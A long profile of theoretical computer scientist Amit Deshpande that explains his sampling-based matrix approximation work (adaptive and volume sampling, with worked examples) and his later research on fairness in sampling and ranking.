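# Amit Deshpande: from matrix sampling at MIT to fair machine learning at Microsoft Research India

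## Doctoral work at MIT: choosing a few rows to represent a matrix

Amit Deshpande is a theoretical computer scientist at Microsoft Research India in Bangalore. His early papers, most of them from his years as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), are about sampling, which here means picking a few rows from a very large table of numbers to represent the whole table. Since 2016 he has also worked on fairness in machine learning.

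Amit Deshpande received a BSc from Chennai Mathematical Institute in 2002 and a PhD from MIT in 2007, according to his Microsoft profile. He then joined Microsoft Research India, where he still works. The database CSAuthors lists at least 47 of his papers from 2002 to 2024, and the first whose title mentions fairness is "How to be Fair and Diverse?", from 2016. His work on fairness often refers to protected groups, which are sets of people who share an attribute, such as gender or caste, on which a decision should not unfairly depend. It also often refers to group fairness, a requirement on how a system treats each such group as a whole, such as equal acceptance rates or a minimum share of the top ranks.

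His first paper dates from his time in Chennai. In *Better lower bounds for locally decodable codes*, Deshpande, Jain and colleagues (2002) improved the known bounds on how long a code must be for a reader to recover any single bit of a message from a few symbols of a damaged copy. At MIT he was in the mathematics department, and the library record of his thesis, Deshpande (2007), *Sampling-based algorithms for dimension reduction*, lists Santosh Vempala and Daniel Spielman as his advisers. With Spielman he studied the simplex method, a standard procedure for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. In *Improved smoothed analysis of the shadow vertex simplex method*, Deshpande and Spielman (2005) bounded the number of steps the method takes when small random noise perturbs the input. Dadush and Huiberts (2017) call this a substantial improvement on the original analysis by Spielman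 and Shang-Hua Teng, and note that Roman Vershynin later improved it again.

Deshpande's thesis came out of the work with Vempala. Vempala's CV lists two more doctoral students from those years, Luis Rademacher in mathematics and Grant Wang in electrical engineering and computer science. Both became Deshpande's coauthors.

### The problem, and a first answer from 1998

Each row of a matrix A with m rows and n columns can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Low-rank approximation replaces A with a matrix whose rows all lie in a space of few dimensions, say k, while keeping the squared error as small as possible. The squared error is the sum of the squared distances between the rows and their replacements. If the rows are a million customers and the columns are products, k might be twenty, roughly one dimension for each broad pattern of taste.

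The singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this problem exactly. It breaks any matrix into perpendicular directions of decreasing weight, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. The top k directions give the best possible approximation, and its error is the sum of the squares of all the singular values after the k-th. But computing the SVD of an m × n matrix takes time of order mn² or m²n, whichever is smaller, and that is too slow for some applications. Some data sets are also too large to hold in memory, so an algorithm can only read through them from start to finish, a few times at most.

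Frieze, Kannan and Vempala (1998), in *Fast Monte-Carlo Algorithms for finding low-rank approximations*, found a way round this. Their method draws rows at random, each with probability proportional to its squared length. After k/ε draws, where ε is an accuracy the user sets, the span of the sample (everything one can build by adding and scaling the sampled rows) contains a k-dimensional approximation for which

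expected error ≤ best error + ε × (sum of the squares of all entries of A).

The method measures the rows in one pass over the data and draws the sample in a second. Its weakness is the last term, which depends on the size of the whole matrix regardless of how well a good approximation could fit. Suppose the squares of the entries add up to a million and the best approximation has error 100. With ε = 0.01, the method may add up to 10,000 to the error, a hundred times the best approximation's error.

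### Sampling in rounds

Deshpande, Rademacher and colleagues (2006), in *Matrix Approximation and Projective Clustering via Volume Sampling*, shrink that term with adaptive sampling, which goes back to the data in rounds to pick more rows. Each row is picked with probability proportional to its squared distance from the span of the rows already picked. In the first round, no rows have been picked yet, so distance is measured from the origin and the rule is the same as the 1998 one.

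In their example, every data point but one lies on a line through the origin, so two dimensions are enough to represent the data exactly. If there are a thousand points on the line and all 1,001 points have the same length, each draw of the first round picks the odd point with probability 1 in 1,001, and a small sample will almost certainly miss it. But once the sample contains any point on the line, all the others on the line are at distance zero from the sample's span. The odd point is then the only row with any weight left, so the second round is certain to pick it.

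The general argument works the same way. Let R be the sum of squared distances from all rows to the span of the current sample. One more round of k/ε rows brings the expected error down to at most the best error plus εR. And R is no larger than the error the previous round left behind. So each round multiplies the leftover by ε and adds the best error once more, and after t rounds

expected error ≤ best error / (1 − ε) + εᵗ × (sum of the squares of all entries of A).

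With ε = 0.1, three rounds reduce the extra term to a thousandth of the total, using 30k rows and six passes over the data. A single round would need 1,000k rows to make the term that small. Using three rounds requires more passes and allows a slightly larger multiple of the best error (1.11 times in this case). The method never changes the matrix, so a matrix made up mostly of zeros still takes little computation to process.

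This half of the paper predates Deshpande's involvement. Rademacher, Vempala and Wang had already presented the rounds, the εᵗ and the example of the odd point in *Matrix Approximation and Projective Clustering via Iterative Sampling*, an MIT technical report from March 2005. They had also proved that every matrix contains 4k²/ε rows whose span holds an approximation within a factor 1 + ε of the best. They did not have volume sampling, as Deshpande and colleagues point out in a note on the paper's earlier versions. The timing suggests that Deshpande had much to do with the idea, but the four published it jointly and do not credit it to any one of them.

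### Volume sampling

Adaptive sampling still leaves an error term tied to the size of the matrix, however small. Volume sampling removes it altogether, by choosing a whole set of k rows at once instead of one row at a time. The probability of a set S is

P(S) = vol(S)² / (sum of vol(T)² over all sets T of k rows).

For two rows, the volume is the area of the parallelogram they span; for three, it is the volume of the slanted box they span. (The paper uses the simplex formed by the rows and the origin, which differs by a constant factor that cancels.) A set has a large volume if its rows are long and point in different directions. Two long rows that are nearly parallel span almost no area, so the method seldom picks them together. This is useful because the second row adds little to the first. With k = 1, the rule again reduces to sampling by squared length.

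The expected error is at most k + 1 times the best error. For example, if the matrix has rows (3,0,0), (0,2,0) and (0,0,1), and k = 2, the error from choosing two rows is the squared length of the third, because the chosen rows capture none of it.

| Pair chosen | Squared area | Probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0,0) and (0,2,0) | 36 | 36/49 | 1 |
| (3,0,0) and (0,0,1) | 9 | 9/49 | 4 |
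| (0,2,0) and (0,0,1) | 4 | 4/49 | 9 |

The expected error is (36 × 1 + 9 × 4 + 4 × 9)/49 = 108/49, or about 2.2. The best possible error is 1 and the bound is 3. Choosing each pair with probability one third would give an expected error of about 4.7.

Squared area times error equals 36 in every line of the table, and this is the key to the proof. The volume of a box is its base times its height, so the squared volume of k + 1 rows equals the squared volume of any k of them times the squared distance of the remaining row from their span. A set's weight times its error is therefore the total squared volume of all the sets formed by adding one more row. Summing this product over all sets of k rows counts every set of k + 1 rows exactly k + 1 times, once for each row that could have been added last, which gives the factor k + 1.

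The last step is to compare the total squared volume of the (k + 1)-sets with that of the k-sets. By a classical fact about determinants, the total for sets of a given size equals the sum of all products of that many different squared singular values. In any product of k + 1 of them, the last factor comes from position k + 1 or later in the list, and the best error is the sum of the squares from those positions. Removing that factor leaves a product of k squares. The total for (k + 1)-sets is therefore at most the total for k-sets times the best error, and the bound follows. In the example the two totals are 36 and 49, and 3 × 36/49 is again 108/49.

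No method of choosing k rows can guarantee a factor smaller than k + 1 for every matrix. For k = 1, take the two rows (1, h) and (−1, h) with h very small. The best line is the horizontal axis, which is h from each point, for a total squared error of 2h². The line through the origin and either point is almost 2h from the other point, so choosing either row gives an error of nearly 4h², about twice the best. Deshpande and colleagues extend this example to higher dimensions using the k + 1 corners of a regular simplex placed just above the origin. The space spanned by any k corners is nearly k + 1 times as far from the last corner as the simplex is from the origin, and the total squared error is close to k + 1 times the best.

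### Getting to k/ε rows

Improving on the crude factor of k + 1 requires more than k rows. Volume sampling can choose the first k, providing the good starting point that adaptive sampling requires. If the starting error is k + 1 times the best possible, one adaptive round of k(k + 1)/ε further rows reduces the excess over the best to ε times the best. Every matrix therefore contains k + k(k + 1)/ε rows whose span holds an approximation within a factor 1 + ε of the best. The number of rows is still of order k²/ε, which is no better than the order in the 2005 report.

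Later in 2006, Deshpande and Vempala's *Adaptive Sampling and Fast Low-Rank Matrix Approximation* reduced the number of rows further by replacing the single large round with a series of small rounds and a larger final one. Each small round takes 2k rows and halves what is left of the starting error, so about log₂(k + 1) of them remove the factor k + 1. The final round takes 4k/ε rows, for a total of at most 4k/ε + 2k log₂(k + 1). For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the number of rows sufficient for the guarantee fell from 4,000 in the 2005 report to 1,110 in the four-author paper and about 470 in this one.

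They also showed that this is close to the limit, because some matrices need more than k/2ε rows (50, for the same k and ε). One example is a matrix with many nearly identical rows, each deviating slightly in its own direction. The best single line runs through the average of all the rows, where the deviations almost cancel. A sample of s rows can only average over s deviations, which leaves an error about 1 + 1/s times the best, so s must grow in proportion to 1/ε.

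This shows that good rows exist, but finding them is harder. Nobody at the time knew an efficient way to do exact volume sampling, and a large matrix has too many sets of k rows to check them all. Deshpande and Vempala instead approximated volume sampling by picking k rows one at a time, each by adaptive sampling. This picks any given set at most k! times as often as exact volume sampling would, which weakens the guarantee from k + 1 to (k + 1)!. In the three-row example, the approximation happens to do slightly better than exact volume sampling, with an expected error of about 1.9. But (k + 1)! is a very weak guarantee, almost 40 million for k = 10. Repeated halving shrinks this factor quickly, and (k + 1) log(k + 1) further rounds, about 38 here, are enough to remove it.

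The resulting algorithm succeeds with probability at least 3/4 and runs in time close to Mk/ε, where M is the number of nonzero entries. It needs somewhat more rows than the existence proof requires, and it reads the matrix 2(k + 1)(log(k + 1) + 1) times. For k = 10 that is about 98 passes, compared with two for the 1998 method.

Small row sets also helped with a harder problem, projective clustering, where the goal is to find j k-dimensional subspaces and assign each point to the nearest one. The problem is NP-hard for two or more subspaces, even if they are lines. But if every cluster contains a few points whose span holds a nearly optimal subspace, an algorithm can try all small sets of points and keep the best combination. For n points in d dimensions, Deshpande and colleagues obtained a running time of d(n/ε) raised to a power of order jk³/ε, and the smaller row sets of the second paper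 reduced k³ to roughly k². This is polynomial time when j and k are fixed. However, the first exponent is of order 160 for two planes and ε = 0.1, so the result shows what is possible in principle but is impractical for real data.

### Other powers of distance

Squared error gives a point twice as far away four times the weight, so a few outliers can pull the whole approximation towards them. Summing unsquared distances reduces their influence. *Sampling-Based Dimension Reduction for Subspace Approximation* (Deshpande and Varadarajan, 2007) covers the general case of minimising the sum of the p-th powers of the distances for any p ≥ 1. Kasturi Varadarajan was at the University of Iowa. Deshpande did most of his share of the work while visiting Georgia Tech, where Vempala had become a professor in August 2006.

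When p is not 2, the SVD is of no use and the optimal subspace has no simple description. The sampling rules stay almost the same, with p-th powers in place of squares, but they needed new proofs. Deshpande and Varadarajan give a geometric argument that tracks the angle between the span of the sample and the optimal subspace. If the best subspace within the current span is still noticeably worse than the optimal one, some data points, which they call witnesses, must lie clearly farther from it than from the optimal one. Sampling by distance picks a witness with reasonable probability, and adding that witness to the sample tilts the span towards the optimal subspace.

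The more general argument gives weaker bounds. For volume sampling, it gives a factor of (k + 1)ᵖ on the sum of p-th powers, which at p = 2 is (k + 1)² rather than the k + 1 from the older algebra. The number of points needed for a (1 + ε) guarantee also grows steeply, on the order of kᵖ⁺³ + (k/ε)ᵖ⁺², ignoring logarithmic factors. But the algorithm finds points whose span contains a nearly optimal k-dimensional subspace, which nobody had done before for p = 1 and general k. It also finds such points for projective clustering, where earlier work had only shown that they exist and then searched through every small set. The thesis combines this material with the results for squared error, and its abstract leads with the bound of roughly k/ε rows.

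### What remained open in 2006

The number of passes was the weak point. In the October 2006 journal version of their paper, Deshpande and colleagues wrote that it would be interesting to know whether an algorithm could find the best row sets efficiently in a small number of passes. Deshpande and Vempala asked the same about their approximate version of volume sampling. They also asked whether exact volume sampling could be made efficient, a question Deshpande took up again in a 2010 paper.

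By then, Petros Drineas and colleagues had independently shown how to find about k log k/ε suitable rows, though their method needed the SVD. Tamás Sarlós had reached a (1 + ε) guarantee in only two passes by keeping random mixtures of all the rows instead of selecting individual ones. For someone who only wants the subspace, this was plainly the better method in 2006. It is less useful to someone who wants to see actual records from the data, such as individual customers, because each mixture combines all of them.

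## Microsoft Research India and the step from sampling to fairness

Deshpande's thesis dates from 2007, and a paper from April 2010 lists Microsoft Research India in Bangalore as his affiliation, so he joined the lab between the two, most likely soon after the thesis. Neither his Microsoft profile nor Ashoka University's notice of his October 2025 talk gives the year.

The laboratory was taking up his subject at that time. Ribeiro (2007), in *Microsoft to research advanced algorithms in India*, reported that the laboratory had formed an algorithms group under Ravindran Kannan, who with Frieze and Vempala wrote the 1998 paper that Deshpande's thesis extends. Padmanabhan Anandan, who ran the laboratory, said that algorithms for very large data would have to work from samples, even if the results were less accurate. Deshpande may well have gone to Bangalore because Kannan was there, but that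 is a guess.

Two Microsoft Research web pages name his theory colleagues. *Cryptography and Complexity* lists him with Satya Lokam, Ramarathnam Venkatesan, Nishanth Chandran, Neeraj Kayal and Navin Goyal. *Algorithms* (2015, last updated in October 2023) adds Ankit Garg, Divya Gupta, Ravishankar Krishnaswamy and Harsha Simhadri, and neither page lists Kannan.

### Making volume sampling efficient

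Kannan and Vempala listed efficient volume sampling as an open problem in a monograph on spectral algorithms. Deshpande and Rademacher solved it in *Efficient volume sampling for row/column subset selection* (2010).

Their algorithm picks the k rows one at a time, as adaptive sampling does, but it also accounts for what each row would leave of the others for later picks. For the first pick, a row's weight is its squared length times a second number. That number is the sum of the squared volumes of all sets of k − 1 other rows, after the part of each that points along the candidate row is removed.

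With the rows (3,0,0), (0,2,0) and (0,0,1) and k = 2, the weights are 9 × (4 + 1) = 45, 4 × (9 + 1) = 40 and 1 × (9 + 4) = 13. The algorithm picks row one first with probability 45/98, or 46%, compared with 9/14, or 64%, under adaptive sampling. It makes the last pick with probability proportional to squared distance, as before. Rows one and two are then chosen together with probability 36/49, exactly as volume sampling requires.

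A computer can find the second number without listing all the sets, because the total squared volume of all sets of a given size is, apart from its sign, a coefficient of the characteristic polynomial, which can be calculated directly from the matrix. For m rows and n columns, the whole procedure takes time of order kmn^ω log n, where n^ω is roughly the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices. The running time therefore grows only in proportion to the number of rows.

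Deshpande and Rademacher also gave a deterministic version that at each step picks the row that keeps the expected error lowest. Its squared error is at most k + 1 times the best possible, matching the lower bound proved in 2006.

Çivril and Magdon-Ismail had proved that finding the k rows with the largest volume is NP-hard, even approximately, but sampling sets in proportion to their squared volume takes only polynomial time. The two results are compatible because there may be so many other sets that a sampler will seldom pick the largest one.

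### The same distribution under another name

Volume sampling can also be described using determinants, as Deshpande and Rademacher mention at the start of their paper. The dot products of every pair of rows form a square table K. For any set of rows, the determinant of the part of K that holds their dot products with one another equals the squared volume they span. If two rows both have squared length 4 and their dot product is d, the determinant is 16 − d², which is 16 when the rows are perpendicular and falls to zero as they become parallel.

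Physicists and probabilists already studied distributions that give each subset a probability proportional to such a determinant, which they called determinantal point processes (DPPs). They used DPPs to describe fermions, particles that repel one another. A DPP with the subset size fixed at k, or k-DPP, is exactly volume sampling. Machine learning researchers use DPPs to choose varied sets of documents, images or recommendations.

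Deshpande's papers began moving in this direction around 2015. ML Anthology's list of his machine-learning papers, *Deshpande, Amit*, includes *On Greedy Maximization of Entropy* from that year, written with Dravyansh Sharma and Ashish Kapoor. In 2016 he wrote several papers on DPPs with Tarun Kathuria, a research fellow in the algorithms group.

One of these had nothing to do with fairness. *Batched Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization via Determinantal Point Processes* (Kathuria, Deshpande and Kohli, 2016) used DPPs to choose which slow or expensive experiments to run at the same time, for example when testing one setting of a model takes days. The method picks the first setting because it looks promising, then draws the rest of the batch from a DPP over the settings that could still turn out best, so that the experiments don't duplicate one another.

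*On Sampling and Greedy MAP Inference of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes* (Kathuria and Deshpande, 2016) came closer to fairness. Kathuria and Deshpande start with an image search for "jaguar", which returns mostly animals and cars and few pictures of the carmaker's logo. A k-DPP is unlikely to correct this, because the logo looks a lot like the animal. They therefore let the user fix how many items come from each category. Sampling separately within each category would also get the numbers right, but in a collection of faces sorted by lighting, it could pick the same person twice under different lights. Their algorithm uses a single distribution over whole sets, so similar items are still unlikely to be picked together, even if they come from different categories.

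To do this they extended the 2010 method by giving each category its own variable in the polynomial. Put rows one and two of the example in one category, with variable x, and row three in another, with variable y. A convenient form of the polynomial is then

(1 + 9x)(1 + 4x)(1 + y).

When multiplied out, it contains the term 36x² for the pair within the first category and the term 13xy for the two mixed pairs together. The coefficients 36 and 13 add up to the 49 from ordinary volume sampling. The number of terms grows very fast with more categories, and the running time for m items in p categories contains the factor m^(p+4).

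### From categories of images to protected groups

In October 2016, *How to be Fair and Diverse?* (Celis, Deshpande and colleagues, 2016) presented the same constrained DPP as a way to draw samples that are both varied and fair. The categories, which in July had been logos and lighting conditions, were now men and women. Kathuria was again a coauthor, and the other two, Elisa Celis and Nisheeth Vishnoi, were at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne. Fairness here means a fixed number of items from each protected group. The DPP draws only sets with the right numbers, each with probability proportional to its squared volume.

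Suppose rows one and two of the example belong to one group and row three to the other, and the sample must contain one row from each. This rules out the pair of rows one and two. The remaining pairs have squared areas 9 and 4, so their probabilities are 9/13 and 4/13. The expected error rises from about 2.2 to 72/13, or about 5.5. That is more than k + 1 = 3 times the best error, so the guarantee of ordinary volume sampling no longer holds under this constraint.

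To see what they would lose by imposing the constraint on real data, Celis and colleagues ran Google image searches for male scientists, female scientists, male painters and female painters, and kept the top 200 distinct images for each term. They compared four ways of drawing a sample: uniformly at random, with a k-DPP, with a separate DPP for each group, and with the fair DPP. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

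The first experiment used images of the scientists, half of them men and half women, and drew samples of 20 to 100 images. The k-DPP's samples were less balanced by gender than those from uniform sampling, probably because a k-DPP favours whichever group's pictures vary more in their visual features, while uniform sampling from balanced data favours neither group. The fair DPP's samples were balanced by design, and their visual diversity did not differ significantly from that of the k-DPP's samples. Using a separate DPP for each group gave equally balanced but less diverse samples, because it ignored similarities between pictures from different groups.

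When men made up as little as 10% of the images and the sample still had to be half male, the fair DPP had few male pictures to choose from, and its samples were significantly less diverse than the k-DPP's. However, the k-DPP's gender balance fell quickly as the bias in the data grew. These results come from one small collection, with the search terms serving as gender labels, and the team reported similar findings for the painters.

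The order of the papers suggests that Deshpande came to fairness through the mathematics. He and Kathuria had a tool for fixing the number chosen from each category, and three months later they and two new coauthors applied it to gender. This is an inference, because his profile and the Ashoka notice list his present interests, including "fixing data bias", but not his reasons for taking up the subject. Celis or Vishnoi may have had the idea of applying the tool to gender. Algorithmic bias was also topical in 2016, and the October paper opens with recent cases of it.

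### A faster sampler, and what it guarantees

The exact algorithm was too slow for these experiments, since m^(p+4) is about 4 × 10¹⁵ for 400 images in two groups. The team instead used a heuristic that starts from a varied set, proposes random swaps and favours those that increase the volume. It works well on ordinary data but fails on some specially built examples.

The slowness comes partly from the problem itself. Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2016), in *On the Complexity of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*, showed that exact sampling takes polynomial time if the number of groups is fixed, but is #P-hard if the number can grow with the data. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and computer scientists think such counting is harder than finding one solution. The proof ties the sampling problem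 to a quantity called the mixed discriminant, which nobody had found an efficient way even to approximate. In practice, the number of groups can easily get large, since two genders, ten age bands and five regions make a hundred combinations.

Celis, Keswani and colleagues (2018), in *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization*, therefore gave up exactness for speed. This is the full version of the October 2016 paper, and it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It cites a finding that women made up 11% of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO", when 27% of chief executives were women. The user decides what counts as fair by setting how many items come from each group, either in proportion to the data or equal for all groups.

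The sampler picks rows one at a time by adaptive sampling, the approximation Deshpande and Vempala used in 2006, but each pick must come from a group that still has places to fill. Picking k of m items with n features each takes time of order mnk, or one pass through the data per item picked. In the three-row example, it gives exactly 9/13 and 4/13 because the rows are perpendicular.

In general the sampler is only approximate, and its guarantee depends on a condition that Celis and colleagues call β-balance. Each group, taken alone, must have singular values at least 1/β times those of the whole data set, position by position. Roughly, every group must vary in all the directions in which the data as a whole vary. Under this condition the sampler returns any given set at most

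k₁! × k₂! × … × kₚ! × β²ᵏ

times as often as the fair DPP would, where k₁, k₂ and so on are the places for each group.

The condition rules out some real failures. Suppose one group has 20 rows in 20 perpendicular directions, the other group repeats ten of those directions, and the sample must include ten rows from each. Only one such sample has nonzero volume. If the sampler chooses from the first group first, the probability that it avoids the second group's ten directions is 1 in 184,756. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is weak. Splitting data at random into two groups gives a β of about √2 in favourable cases, and with five places per group the factor is then almost 15 million. Experiments on images and on the Adult data set of personal incomes provide better evidence for the sampler, which markedly improved fairness while slightly reducing diversity.

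The 2018 paper also has a theorem on why the quotas change the sampling distribution only slightly. The paper measures this change, the "price of fairness", by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here this equals the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the probability that an ordinary k-DPP would meet the quotas by chance. In the three-row example, q is 13/49 and the price is about 1.3. Under some further conditions, the theorem shows that the price is close to zero if each group's items effectively span only as many dimensions as the group has places. But in that case an ordinary k-DPP would nearly always meet the quotas anyway, so the theorem is of little use for data on which the constraint matters.

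### Fair labels and missing data

Deshpande also came to fairness by working with colleagues outside the theory group, starting from a different idea of what is fair. These colleagues were Amit Sharma at Microsoft Research India, and Siddharth Barman and Arpita Biswas at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc). *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) holds that people with the same probability of an outcome should get the same decision. For example, police searching cars for contraband should search everyone whose probability of carrying it is above a single threshold, regardless of group. The decision a person gets under this rule is their fair label. In *Fairness vs Efficiency*, a talk on the joint work, Barman described fairness as accuracy with respect to these labels.

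The share of people for whom a classifier departs from the fair label is its infra-marginality. The main theorem is

infra-marginality ≤ error rate + δ,

where δ is the average distance between people's true probabilities and their fair labels. The proof is short. For a person with probability p, the chance that a yes-or-no decision is wrong is the distance between the decision (1 or 0) and p. The distance from the decision to the fair label can't exceed the distance from the decision to p plus the distance from p to the label. Averaging over everyone gives the bound.

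So an accurate classifier is also fair in this sense if δ is small, meaning most outcomes are close to certain. If half the population has probability 0.6, the other half has 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, then δ is 0.4 and even the most accurate classifier has an error rate of 0.4. The bound is then 0.8, which is almost uninformative, even though that classifier matches every fair label.

This view is in tension with the image papers, which defined fairness by numbers per group. In experiments on simulated data and on real income and medical-expense data, Biswas and colleagues found that putting more weight on group fairness increased infra-marginality. They argue that group constraints suit cases where the law defines the groups that matter, and that a single threshold suits cases where the true probabilities are known.

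Those probabilities are often unknown because a bank, for example, only sees whether the people it lent to repay. Goel, Amayuelas, Deshpande and Sharma addressed this problem in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). They used causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to represent why records are missing and work out which quantities can still be estimated. If a bank approved loans based only on recorded income, the repayment rate among borrowers at each income level also applies to the applicants it refused at that level. The rate may not apply to them if loan officers also relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews. The team also used this framework to design a fair procedure for decisions made in several stages, but its fairness and accuracy are unpredictable if the causal graph is wrong.

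The paper appeared at the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Deshpande and Monojit Choudhury, an applied scientist at Microsoft, published *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* at the same conference. It extends the question of fairness from groups of people to languages.

### Did the theory group turn to fairness?

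The *Algorithms* page lists "Fairness in Machine Learning" as one of the group's four current focus areas. But none of the eight other permanent researchers on the page coauthored any of the papers with "fair" or "fairness" in the title that ML Anthology lists for Deshpande.

The group members who did write on fairness with Deshpande were current or former research fellows. Kathuria worked on the 2016 and 2018 papers. Kulin Shah was the first author of *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues), which is about minimising the error rate of the worst-off group. Kirankumar Shiragur, a former fellow who was back at the laboratory by 2025, co-wrote *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* with him (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). Elsewhere in the laboratory, Netrapalli and Natarajan, who are not on the algorithms group's list, lectured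 on fairness at a summer workshop (*Fairness in Machine Learning*).

Deshpande took up fairness while continuing to work on his other subjects. Of the 19 papers that ML Anthology lists for him from 2018 onwards, 11 have "fair" or "fairness" in the title, and the others include papers on clustering and on the robustness of neural networks.

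## Fair ranking with Anand Louis and students at the Indian Institute of Science

Between 2021 and 2024, Deshpande published four papers on fair ranking and one on fair clustering with Anand Louis, an associate professor of computer science at IISc, and Sruthi Gorantla, Louis's doctoral student. Gorantla is the first author on all five and describes Deshpande on her web page as a close collaborator.

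Deshpande and Louis had already worked together on clustering, writing *On Euclidean k-Means Clustering with alpha-Center Proximity* (2019) with Apoorv Vikram Singh. k-means clustering places k centres so that the squared distances from the data points to their nearest centres are small. Center proximity means that every point is closer to its own centre than to any other, by at least a factor α. The first paper with "fairness" in its title on dblp's list of Louis's publications, *Anand Louis*, is about packing problems, and Louis posted it with Deval Patel and Arindam Khan in June 2020. The first such paper with Deshpande and Gorantla followed in October.

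Louis also wrote four conference papers with Vempala, Deshpande's doctoral adviser, between 2011 and 2016. Louis's IISc page does not name his own adviser, and the papers alone do not show that he was Vempala's student.

### Underranking

Reserving places near the top of a ranking for one group pushes members of other groups down. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020), in *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, studied how far an individual item must fall, a harm they call underranking. A ranking has underranking γ if no item's final rank is more than γ times its rank by merit. Falling from first place to third is therefore a factor of 3, while falling from 101st to 103rd is a factor of only about 1.02. The paper appeared at ICML in 2021.

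If six candidates have the merit order A1 A2 A3 A4 B1 B2 and two of the top four places are reserved for group B, only two members of group A can stay in the top four. At least one of A1, A2 and A3 must therefore fall to fifth place or lower, which worsens that candidate's rank by a factor of at least 5/3. The order A1 A2 B1 B2 A3 A4 achieves exactly 5/3. Putting B1 and B2 at the top would satisfy the same quota, but A1 would fall from first to third, a factor of 3.

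The general lower bound uses the same kind of counting. Suppose the n best items all belong to one group, and the fairness limits allow that group at most a share s of the places in each block of ranks, such as a page of search results. If no item may fall by more than a factor γ, all n items must be within the top γn ranks. But the limits allow at most sγn of them there, so

γ ≥ 1/s.

The share s is the smaller of the group's own maximum and what remains after the other groups receive their minimums. In a long list, some items must fall by a factor of about 2 if s is one half, or 5 if s is one fifth.

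The team's algorithm starts by stretching the merit order. It splits the order into small batches and puts each batch at the start of its own block, leaving the rest of the block empty. The batches are small enough to respect the limits even if every item in one comes from the same group. With blocks of four and batches of two, the example becomes

A1 A2 _ _ | A3 A4 _ _ | B1 B2 _ _

The algorithm then fills the gaps from the top down. For each gap, it moves up the best later item from a group still short of its minimum in that block. Once all the minimums are met, it moves up the best later item from any group below its maximum. Here it moves B1 and B2 into third and fourth place, which gives the 5/3 ranking above. Stretching moves an item down by at most the ratio of block size to batch size (2 in this case), and the later steps only move items up.

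When the limits apply to separate blocks, this guarantee equals the lower bound, so no better guarantee is possible. If the limits must hold for every run of k consecutive ranks, including runs that span two blocks, the algorithm may violate them by a small proportion, and the bound on underranking is slightly weaker. Both guarantees apply only to the upper part of the ranking, where no group has run out of items.

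Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis tested the algorithm on two data sets. One contains 1,000 German adults ranked by their Schufa credit scores, with people under 25 (15% of the data) or under 35 as the protected group. The other contains nearly 7,000 criminal defendants scored by a tool called COMPAS for their risk of reoffending. The team ranked defendants with the lowest risk first and took African Americans (55%) or women (19%) as the protected group. Each of these groups was underrepresented in the top 100 ranks.

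They compared the algorithm with two others. One, by Deshpande's former coauthors Celis and Vishnoi with Damian Straszak, finds the ranking with the highest total utility that meets the limits. It gave protected groups about the same representation as the new algorithm, but its underranking was worse. The other, a greedy method called FA\*IR by Meike Zehlike and colleagues, had similar underranking but gave protected groups too few places. The new algorithm was also the fastest. With limits covering all 1,000 people in the German data, it took 1.8 seconds, compared with 3.5 for FA\*IR and 301 for Celis and colleagues' method.

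The main objection is that underranking is a harm only if the original order reflects merit. Gorantla and colleagues concede that a true merit ranking "may be debatable or unavailable". They also cite evidence that the Schufa scores used in their tests are biased against young adults, and the COMPAS scores against African Americans and women. Some of the underranking they measured may therefore correct errors in the original order.

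### Fairness in every ranking

The next paper, *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2022), avoids comparing merit between groups. Its algorithms need only a merit order within each group and the minimum and maximum number of the top k places that each group may have. This reduces the problem of biased scores but doesn't determine how to combine the groups' lists, so the algorithms merge them randomly. The paper appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2023.

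Random rankings also spread opportunities, because companies that hire through the same recruitment system would all see the same people at the top of a fixed ranking. But a random ranking can be fair on average even when every list it produces is unfair. In *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness*, Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues (2023) give the example of a recruiter who sees ten candidates, all from one group or all from the other, depending on a coin toss. Each group gets five places on average, which is ex-ante fairness. But neither possible list is balanced, so the procedure lacks ex-post fairness, which requires every output to be fair.

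Gorantla and colleagues set out three axioms for a random ranking:

1. Members of the same group always appear in their merit order.
2. Every split of the places that meets the limits is equally likely, and no other split ever occurs.
3. Given the split and the places already filled, any two groups are as likely to take the next two places in one order as in the other.

The third axiom rules out procedures that give each group the right number of places but always put one group at the bottom. The team proved, by working backwards from the last two places, that only one distribution satisfies all three axioms. To draw a ranking from it, one chooses at random how many places each group gets, shuffles the group labels, and fills each group's places in merit order.

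For a shortlist of four in which groups A and B must each have between one and three places, the result is as follows.

| Places for A and B | Possible orders of the labels | Probability of each order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1/12 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 1/18 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 1/12 |

Each split has probability 1/3, and each of the four places goes to group A half the time. In general, a group's chance of getting any particular place, including the first, is between its minimum and maximum shares of the list, which no fixed ranking can offer.

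The second axiom makes the choice of limits very important, but the axioms do not help with that choice. With two groups, ten places and no limits, there are eleven possible splits, and a list drawn entirely from one group would come up 2 times in 11.

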